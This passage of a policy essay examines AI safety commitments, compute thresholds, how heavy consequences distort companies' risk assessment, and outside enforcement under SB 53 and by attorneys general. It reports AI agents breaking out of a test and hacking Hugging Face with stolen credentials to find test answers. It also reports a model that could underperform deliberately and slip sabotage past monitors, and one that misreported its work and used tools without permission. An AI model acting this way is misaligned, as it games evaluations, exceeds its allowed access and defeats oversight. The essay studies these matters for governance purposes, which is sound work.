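Congress could change the rule at any time, but it acted much faster on saccharin than on pesticides. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000. Pesticide residues stayed under the clause until the Food Quality Protection Act of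 1996, which passed the House unanimously and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm for both raw and processed food.

The repeal was partial, and the clause still covers food and colour additives. In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, although it said the cancer arises through a mechanism that humans don't have.

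A compute threshold drifts in the opposite direction, because a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year. In both cases the wording stays fixed while the level it sets in practice changes with technology. The Delaney Clause was probably tolerable because society can manage without a particular dye. A similar rule for AI might prohibit any model that gives measurable help to a weapon-maker, and as tests became more sensitive, it could end up covering almost every useful model. But a mistaken exception to the AI rule could also do far more harm than any food dye.

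### The case for bright lines

Despite these problems, a fixed numerical line can be worth having because the alternatives have problems too. Supporters of the Delaney Clause argued that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, and a flat rule meant that regulators didn't have to fight manufacturers over every estimate. A line that leaves nothing to interpret is most useful when the company knows more than the regulator and has a reason to slant its answers.

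Compute is unusually good in this respect. Heim and Koessler note that developers can estimate it before training starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a company that uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a weaker model, although evasion is easier now that companies can switch to other methods. The threshold spares small companies, since only expensive training runs reach it. Direct estimates of capability or risk track danger more closely, but they are harder to make, and some come too late.

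Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as a first filter. Crossing the compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should usually determine which safeguards the model needs. They would also allow precautionary safeguards at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, agrees that compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny.

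The right threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, and either a $1 million evaluation or a $1 billion pause would prevent it. The evaluation is worth requiring whenever the chance of danger is above 0.01%, but the pause only when it is above 10%. A regulator can therefore set the threshold for evaluations very low and accept many false alarms. If the same threshold automatically triggered a pause, each false alarm would cost $1 billion.

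A filter can be adjustable and still be hard for developers to argue away. The EU's AI Office can change the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold, for instance, but a developer can't escape the current threshold by reinterpreting its own test results.

The loss limit may also make more sense as a trigger for closer inspection. If it had been the sole condition for stopping work, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Używed as a trigger, it would at least have shown when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in 2026, and regulators could add a capability score to catch models like o3. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to admit outside evaluators, who could do the inspecting. But the limit would only select which models to inspect, and inspections for biological weapons risk have so far been inconclusive.

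## How a heavy automatic consequence affects risk assessment

When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to make a judgement. Under most safety frameworks that person works for the developer, which has a strong interest in the answer if the threshold triggers a pause. The argument that this distorts risk assessment goes like this:

1. If the company finds that a model has crossed the threshold, it must do something very expensive.
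2. The people who make the finding work for the company, and often own shares in it.
3. They are therefore under pressure to conclude that the model is below the threshold, or that the existing safeguards are good enough.
4. When the evidence is ambiguous, this pressure can change their conclusion without anyone lying.

If this is right, making a duty heavier can make it less likely to take effect. Take the earlier example of a dangerous model that would do $10 billion of damage, and suppose the developer would bear a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost customers. If a finding of danger triggers a $1 million evaluation, society gains whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.01%, and the developer gains whenever it is above 0.1%. They disagree only about models that are almost certainly harmless. If the finding triggers a $1 billion pause, society gains above 10%, but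 the developer never gains, because even at 100% it only breaks even. A purely self-interested developer would never make the finding, even about the models that most need a pause.

Real assessors also care about the danger itself, and some took the job because of that concern. How much the pressure affects their assessments is therefore an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from two companies.

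### The pressure at Anthropic

Karnofsky, who advised on Anthropic's old policy before he led the rewrite, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the old policy affected risk assessment. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds, for more advanced weapons work and for automated research, within two years. Under the old policy, this would have forced a pause or slowdown, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage Anthropic and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

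His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, since it doesn't make his employer look good, but it is weaker evidence that the pressure changed nothing. People rarely notice when incentives have slightly affected their judgement, and nobody outside the company has checked the decisions he has in mind. He was also arguing for a new policy, and describing pressure under the old one helps his case.

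In comments on the post, Habryka recalls employees telling him that Anthropic was on track to withstand state-backed hackers. He thought this was absurd and expected the company to change the requirement before having to meet it, which is roughly what happened. The employees' optimism is consistent with the pressure that Karnofsky describes, but ordinary overconfidence could also explain it, and remarks at social events are not formal assessments.

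Anthropic has acted on a threshold when the consequence was bearable. In May 2025 it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause pledge, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The distortion argument predicts this pattern. However, the models had also become much more capable by November, and Anthropic made the announcement in a share prospectus, where hiding bad news from investors is legally risky.

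### Working to the letter of the rule

A burdensome requirement can also distort the work people do to comply with it. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on limiting outgoing data, and Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from duller fixes. He still considers the limits a fairly good bet. A model's weights are a very large file, so limiting outgoing data makes them slow to copy.

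Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets this weaker standard even without the limits on outgoing data. The company therefore put much of its effort into limits that were unnecessary under the weaker reading and still didn't satisfy the stricter one.

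The next level up had the opposite problem, because the goal was so remote that it hardly guided the work. Karnofsky saw a choice between long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. The threat of a pause was greatest at this level, but he found that the work no longer had the urgency of the ASL-3 work.

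Karnofsky's third concern is backlash. He expects that if a company dropped a strict pledge just as the pledge began to constrain it, the public would find the pledge unreasonable, and safety advocates in general would lose credibility. He also thinks that a company that paused alone today would look deluded, because it could show only that it had failed to prove its model safe, not that the model was dangerous. This concern is more speculative than his others because he is predicting how people would react to an event that hadn't happened when he wrote, and their reaction would depend a lot on how worried they were about AI at the time.

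### What the ASL-3 standard achieved

The same policy also produced Karnofsky's main success story, better resistance to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy created pressure to make such jailbreaks harder. Other teams then had to build them into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Anthropic also had to decide which customers to exempt, and partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

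The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. The company also wrote a public report explaining why it thought it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when someone later proposed changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks the policy influenced people mostly because everyone knew the leadership had set the goal in public, and less because of the threat of a pause.

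The ASL-3 work was done under both the public goals and the threat, so we can't tell from it how well the goals would have worked alone. Karnofsky admits that this is an open question. The answer matters for the new policy, which keeps the goals but drops the threat.

He concludes from these experiences that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Jailbreak resistance was both, while ASL-3 security was only one or the other, depending on how staff interpreted it, and the higher levels were far out of reach. Similarly, he says he would run a faster 5K by trying for a personal record than for a world record. He adds that the target must be worth reaching in most plausible futures, because an achievable goal can still waste effort.

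The pattern is easier to see afterwards than to apply in advance. Karnofsky himself says only that jailbreak resistance "turned out" to be achievable. Setting targets by what is achievable also changes what a target means. Anthropic based its old targets on what would keep the risk low, which might be a safeguard that nobody can build. If a company only sets targets it expects to reach, none of them will ever require it to stop. The company also has a reason to be pessimistic about what it can achieve, which distorts that judgment in the same way that a heavy automatic consequence distorts its risk assessment.

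Habryka doubts that the success was worth much. He thinks ten hours of jailbreaking is a tiny fraction of the time it would take to build a biological weapon, so the filters would barely inconvenience anyone seriously trying to build one. He accepts that Anthropic may have met the ASL-3 standard. If he is right on both points, the company satisfied the wording of a rule without getting much of the protection it was meant to provide. He also says he has spent only about five hours on the question. ASL-3 is mainly about people with basic technical training, who may be unable to do what takes an expert ten hours, especially if the company bans suspicious accounts. Still, the effort that went into the filters is not a measure of how much they improved safety.

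### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI had also attached a heavy consequence to a threshold, and in 2026 it reported that one of its models had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal group recommends whether a model has crossed the threshold, using "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees the process, but no outsider has to agree.

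The events of August and September 2026 began with an accident. Seetharaman, a Reuters journalist, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks. The rest of the sequence comes from the company's own posts:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls.
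- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company had restarted the large run on 28 August, and it now judged the safeguards good enough for release.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

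OpenAI seems to have paused the training mainly on management's judgement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, but this is only partly true. The framework set the threshold, and the finding of 7 August led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools. But the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI kept the largest run on hold while it worked out higher standards for training, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety.

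OpenAI also never halted all development of Astra. It could defend this by saying that it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical rating. The automatic consequence was also much lighter than the word "halt" suggests, because the framework's halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI can do that by itself, although it must also protect the model during development.

Even so, OpenAI made a costly finding about its own model, which counts against a simple version of the argument that heavy consequences distort risk assessment. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. It announced its preliminary conclusion the morning after reaching it, although it could have waited for more tests.

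The confirmed rating is weaker evidence of candour because OpenAI published it in the same post as the finding that the safeguards were sufficient. By then the rating did the company little harm, and it may even have helped sales by advertising the model's skill at security work. OpenAI alone made the judgement that mattered commercially, which was whether the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI published evidence on both sides of its decision. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes get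 sabotage past the company's monitors. An outside assessor might have reached the same decision, but nobody can tell from OpenAI's decision alone.

A few weeks later, with no comparable threshold in place, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October, was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks on its own. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

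The 2025 framework has no threshold for either failing. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It lists minimal signs of deception among the arguments OpenAI might use to show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, but sets no limit. So the decision seems to have rested on the judgement of OpenAI's managers and safety staff. The decision supports Karnofsky's view that a company can reach an unwelcome conclusion when no rule forces it to act. It may have been easier to reach because the company would lose only one release. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, and OpenAI expected its next models to be better still. But outsiders don't know where "the bar" was, so they can't predict whether OpenAI will apply it to a model that it needs more.

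### Softer duties or independent assessors

Besides softening the duty to pause, another way to deal with distorted assessments is to have someone outside the company assess the risk. Even a company that no longer has to pause when it finds a danger still loses sales if it finds that its product is unsafe. Gallagher makes this case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, using examples collected by the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies.

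Google's case is the most useful example here because its commitment required only some testing and paperwork, not a pause. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

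OpenAI had a heavier duty when, in the same month, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that OpenAI thought the wording of its *Preparedness Framework* was ambiguous, and read it as requiring safeguards against misalignment only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that. The framework mentions such autonomy where it describes the risk, but not in the list of required safeguards, and another passage calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High. OpenAI's reading is therefore hard to defend, but nobody outside the company had the authority to reject it before the release.

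The xAI example fits Karnofsky's argument better, because a strict rule with an automatic consequence led the company to find an exception. The company's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

These cases come from a critic of the companies and don't show how often self-assessment goes wrong. But they suggest it can go wrong under light duties as well as heavy ones.

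To compare the two remedies using the earlier numbers, suppose a milder rule requires a safeguard that costs $100 million and prevents 80% of the damage. The developer makes a finding only when it gains by it, while an outsider makes one whenever society gains. The table shows society's expected loss in billions of dollars.

| Chance of danger | Developer judges, pause required | Developer judges, safeguard required | Outsider judges, pause required | Outsider judges, safeguard required |
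|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

If the developer must judge the danger, the milder duty is never worse than the duty to pause in these cases and is usually far better, because the developer never orders the pause. This is Karnofsky's point. But when the danger is very likely, the loss under the milder duty is almost twice the loss when an outsider orders a pause. When the danger is unlikely, an outsider would require the safeguard but the developer would not. An outsider who could choose between the two duties would do best in every row.

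The table assumes that the outsider knows as much as the developer and has no bias. Karnofsky worries that a reviewer would handle very sensitive information, and that the company could hardly answer an unreasonable public verdict without revealing private details. He thinks it is hard to find a reviewer without a conflict of interest, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. He also doubts that government agencies want to give public opinions on particular companies. When he wrote, Anthropic had tried external review only in part, on one of its four categories of risk.

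An outside reviewer can also err towards caution, since the public will blame it for a danger it missed, while the company bears the losses from an unnecessary pause. That is a reason to let reviewers report their findings before giving them the power to impose a pause. Karnofsky concedes that version 3.0 of the RSP should ideally have required outside review at a lower level of capability. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could help create the missing reviewers by promising to work with them, which would show future demand for their services.

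Honest reporting can only achieve so much by itself. If a company reports that the risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway, it will probably face less scrutiny than if it had broken a pledge to pause. A policy that requires reporting but not a pause therefore makes it easier to admit a danger, but also makes the admission less useful.

Independent assessors also need a substantive standard to check against. Gallagher notes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to satisfy the law. It was much thinner than the RSP and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor would probably find that the company had followed it, but that would be little evidence of safety. Gallagher's model is financial auditing, in which a specialist nonprofit writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight. The policy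 analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that they shouldn't write the technical details, and favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods. These bodies would need protection from the same pressure, because a developer that can choose its assessor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

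## Outside enforcers who can block a change

An outside assessor can report that a model is dangerous, but the company may release it anyway. An outside enforcer, such as an attorney general or a court, can compel the company to keep its promise. This power makes the promise more credible, but it can also lock in a bad rule if the company needs the enforcer's consent to change it.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

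If five independent parties must all consent to a change, and each approves a good change 90% of the time, the chance that all five approve it is $0.9^5$, or 59%. About two in five good changes would therefore be blocked.

Vetoes also stop bad changes. Suppose half of all proposed changes are bad, and each party approves a bad change 30% of the time. If a good change is worth 1, the last two columns show the average value of a proposal when a bad change is worth −1 and when it is worth −10.

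| Consents required | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass | Average value, equal harm | Average value, tenfold harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | −4.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.30 | −1.05 |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.8% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Two consents are best when the harm is equal, and four when it is ten times as great. A proposal to drop a safeguard against catastrophe is probably closer to the last column, while a new testing schedule is closer to the column before it. Requiring the same number of consents for every change therefore makes little sense.

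A rule requiring approval from any four of the five parties would do better than every row in the table, passing 92% of good changes and 3% of bad ones. But outside enforcers rarely vote as a single body. For instance, two state attorneys general have separate legal powers, and neither can outvote the other.

The calculation also assumes that the parties judge independently. If they all rely on the same report from the company, they will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all five parties always make the same decision, so the extra vetoes block no additional changes, good or bad.

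Enforcers may also know too little to recognise a good change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, from the rules for sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. With simple software, the main obstacle is trade secrecy, which disclosure removes. Recent frontier models can detect tests and change their behaviour, so an overseer with full access to the weights and training logs may still be unable to judge them. Rost rated all six cases alone, and warns that the sample can't show whether the difficulty comes from the models or from the weaker institutions that oversee them. If the problem is real, the arithmetic above no longer holds, because an enforcer who can't tell good changes from bad will approve both equally often. If five enforcers had to consent and each approved 60% of changes,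 8% of the good changes and 8% of the bad ones would pass, and the vetoes would only preserve the original rule.

Enforcers may also refuse a change even when they understand the case for it. A court may hold a company to the old meaning of a text, as the appeals courts did with the Delaney Clause, even if the judges can see that the result is silly. Or an enforcer may see that a change is good but withhold consent until the company offers something in return.

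### Three legal settings

AI developers have faced at least three kinds of outside enforcer, with quite different powers:

| Setting | Who can enforce | What they can enforce | Who can release the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company's own published framework, and the law's reporting duties | The company, for its framework; the legislature, for the law |
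| OpenAI's charitable purposes | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Use of charitable assets for the mission, and the conditions of the 2025 restructuring | The attorneys general, or in some cases a court |
| Musk v. OpenAI | A co-founder and donor | Promises that he says OpenAI made about remaining a charity | Musk, by settling, or the court, by ruling against him |

### SB 53 and the freedom to amend

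AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it updates the framework. The law makes whatever the company writes in its framework enforceable, but does not set the level of any threshold or safeguard.

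The company can still rewrite its framework without approval or advance notice, so the attorney general can punish a breach but can't block an amendment. The company has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so it can drop a promise up to a month before explaining why. The law separately forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in that explanation, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

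The penalties are small by industry standards, at most $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't define how to count violations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, that it is legally unclear what a violation is. If a pause would cost $1 billion, as in the earlier example, a company could pay the maximum penalty for a hundred violations with a tenth of that. The penalty is a decent reason to keep promises that cost little, such as running a test on schedule. For expensive promises, the bad publicity of a lawsuit probably matters more.

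The attorney general also has to know about a breach to act on it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The whistleblower rules are fairly strong. A developer may not use a contract to stop its risk staff from telling the attorney general about a violation. If it punishes someone who has done so, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had other reasons. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

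*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), explains why SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies and tries to generate evidence for later laws. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The legislature saw the danger of lock-in and avoided it, but the resulting law binds companies rather loosely.

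#### The first disputes

The first known dispute over compliance came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the company's framework, and that it had tried to clarify the framework's ambiguous wording in the safety report it published with the model.

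In a case like this, an enforcer might insist on an outdated text. But even a strict attorney general could not have bound OpenAI permanently to the watchdog's reading, because the company was free to amend the sentence and publish its reasons. It is more worrying that a developer may not need to amend its framework at all if it can settle the framework's meaning in a safety report for the model at issue.

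SB 53 then failed to cover the most serious incident of 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to KQED, OpenAI's models reasoned that the platform might be storing the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials to get in. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm (serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in fit none of these, a gap that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

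Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI proposed tightening SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislature's session ended ten days later. Governor Newsom then signed two AI auditing laws that OpenAI supported. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from doing certain audits from 2029. Neither law requires developers to monitor models in training. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) also focuses on auditing, data brokers and children's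 safety rather than on SB 53.

A useful change to SB 53 seems to have been slow to arrive, but no enforcer blocked it. Only the legislature can change the statute, and this change would have made it stricter. Meanwhile, OpenAI could adopt the same monitoring on its own, and largely did.

#### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was able to act without an amendment. He announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. The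 complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. The company also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

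A developer that amends its safety framework is still bound by nuisance law. If California Attorney General Rob Bonta wins an injunction, OpenAI could have to ask a judge before changing how it tests its models. That would give someone with no special knowledge of AI a veto over technical practice. California courts can modify an injunction when the facts or the law have materially changed, or when justice requires it, but applying to a court takes time, and AI testing changes every few months.

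The complaint also illustrates how little an enforcer may know. It states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, an office with legal power to demand documents still couldn't establish what had happened, and it would struggle to judge whether a new test environment was an improvement.

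So far, SB 53 does not appear to have blocked or delayed any change to a safety framework. Anthropic's legal framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Zhu, and OpenAI began rewriting its rules after the July incident.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity's directors can't release it from its purposes on their own. Its beneficiaries are the public, who have no practical way to agree to a change or to sue, so state attorneys general act for them. Delaware had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California because the charity operated and held assets there.

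In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The new corporation would have run and controlled the business, leaving the nonprofit with shares and charitable projects. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. Both offices accepted the revised plan on 28 October 2025.

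*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation with "extensive negotiations". Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety, and stay in California.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out conditions in a statement of no objection:

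- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

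These conditions mostly specify who makes decisions and for what purpose. They contain no compute limit or test score that could become outdated, and the committee can respond to a danger nobody foresaw in 2025. OpenAI can still revise its thresholds, which are easier to change than the conditions and more likely to need changing.

This is the clearest case of an outside enforcer affecting a major change at an AI developer. The attorneys general delayed the restructuring and altered it. How much they improved it depends on whether the nonprofit's mission-bound board will sometimes use its control to refuse a profitable but dangerous release, or will approve whatever management wants, as it might, since most of its members also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI still got the conventional share structure it had said it needed to raise money, so the delay doesn't seem to have deprived it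 of the plan's main benefit.

The attorneys general may not deserve all the credit, since former employees, charities and Elon Musk had also attacked the original plan. Those critics could argue or sue, but the attorneys general had much clearer authority to go to court on the public's behalf. OpenAI also mentioned its talks with them in its announcement.

The promise to stay in California is an example of an enforcer trading consent for something else. It keeps jobs and tax revenue in the state and may make the company easier to supervise, but it has little to do with whether the new structure serves humanity. This concession was modest, but with more enforcers, each asking for a concession to its own voters, a company could end up abandoning a change that all of them thought sensible.

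It is also unclear how well the attorneys general can hold OpenAI to the bargain. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has since written to complain that the company's commercial conduct conflicts with its commitments to Bonta. Bonta's November lawsuit names both the corporation and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as defendants, but its caption cites consumer protection and nuisance law, not charity law. A safety committee had the power to halt releases when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but that power didn't help because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not released them.

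### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars, and now runs a competitor, xAI. He first sued OpenAI in 2024, in a case known as both *Musk v. OpenAI* and *Musk v. Altman*. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had persuaded him to donate by promising a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public, and then turned it into a business. His claims included breach of contract, breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment.

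He asked the court to stop the restructuring while the case went on. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, finding that he had not shown he was likely enough to win, but she offered an early trial on the central claims. OpenAI completed the restructuring seven months later, and the corporation it created was still in business when Bonta sued it in November 2026. His lawsuit did not block the change, but it may have added to the pressure for the May 2025 revision, though it is impossible to say how much.

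Unlike an attorney general, a private plaintiff sues on his own behalf. Musk sued over what OpenAI had told him, and he could settle on terms that suited him without asking the public. He also had a competing interest, since anything that slowed OpenAI's fundraising would help his company xAI. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped its conversion. A plaintiff with such interests may fight a change just as hard when it is a good one.

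Private lawsuits can still help the public, because each side can make the other hand over documents. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition relied in its letter on evidence from Musk's case, which it read as showing that OpenAI's leaders had judged the governance structure by what they personally stood to gain. An attorney general could use the same evidence.

Letting many private plaintiffs enforce a rule would create a problem similar to giving many parties a veto, because the chance that at least one objects grows with their number. Suppose 20 people could sue over a harmless departure from an outdated rule, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one lawsuit would be 88%. SB 53 avoids this because only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties, and that office can decline to bring a pointless one.

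None of the three settings offers a clear example of an outside enforcer blocking a change that would have made AI safer. This is only weak evidence that such blocking is rare. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it gives nobody a veto over the frameworks. The restructuring was one negotiation, and people disagree about which version was better. Companies may also abandon changes they expect an enforcer to reject, which would leave no public trace.

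### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

Enforcement can also weaken commitments when they are first written. Promising less is the simplest protection for a company that expects others to enforce its framework. Suppose one company promises ten safety tests, another promises five, and both run nine. Under SB 53, only the company that promised ten has broken the law, even though both did the same amount of testing.

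Anthropic's documents fit this pattern. Its legal duties attach to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher noted is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu adds that its promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days follows California's statute almost word for word. The changelog describes all four versions, but Anthropic has removed the texts of the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check the descriptions.

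Lawyers might well have recommended two documents even if Anthropic had no wish to limit its liability. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten specific subjects, the EU has its own requirements, and regulators can use a single compliance document more easily than a policy written for staff and the public. The RSP also covers matters that the statute doesn't mention, such as what the whole industry should do. Whatever the motive, keeping the documents separate does limit Anthropic's liability, at least if a court accepts that only the thinner one is the company's framework under SB 53.

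Karnofsky gives more direct evidence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first RSP if he had seen later loosening as dishonourable in itself, as critics do. No court could enforce the RSP in 2023, so his statement is about criticism rather than lawsuits. If fear of criticism would have been enough to shrink the policy, fear of lawsuits would presumably have shrunk it at least as much.

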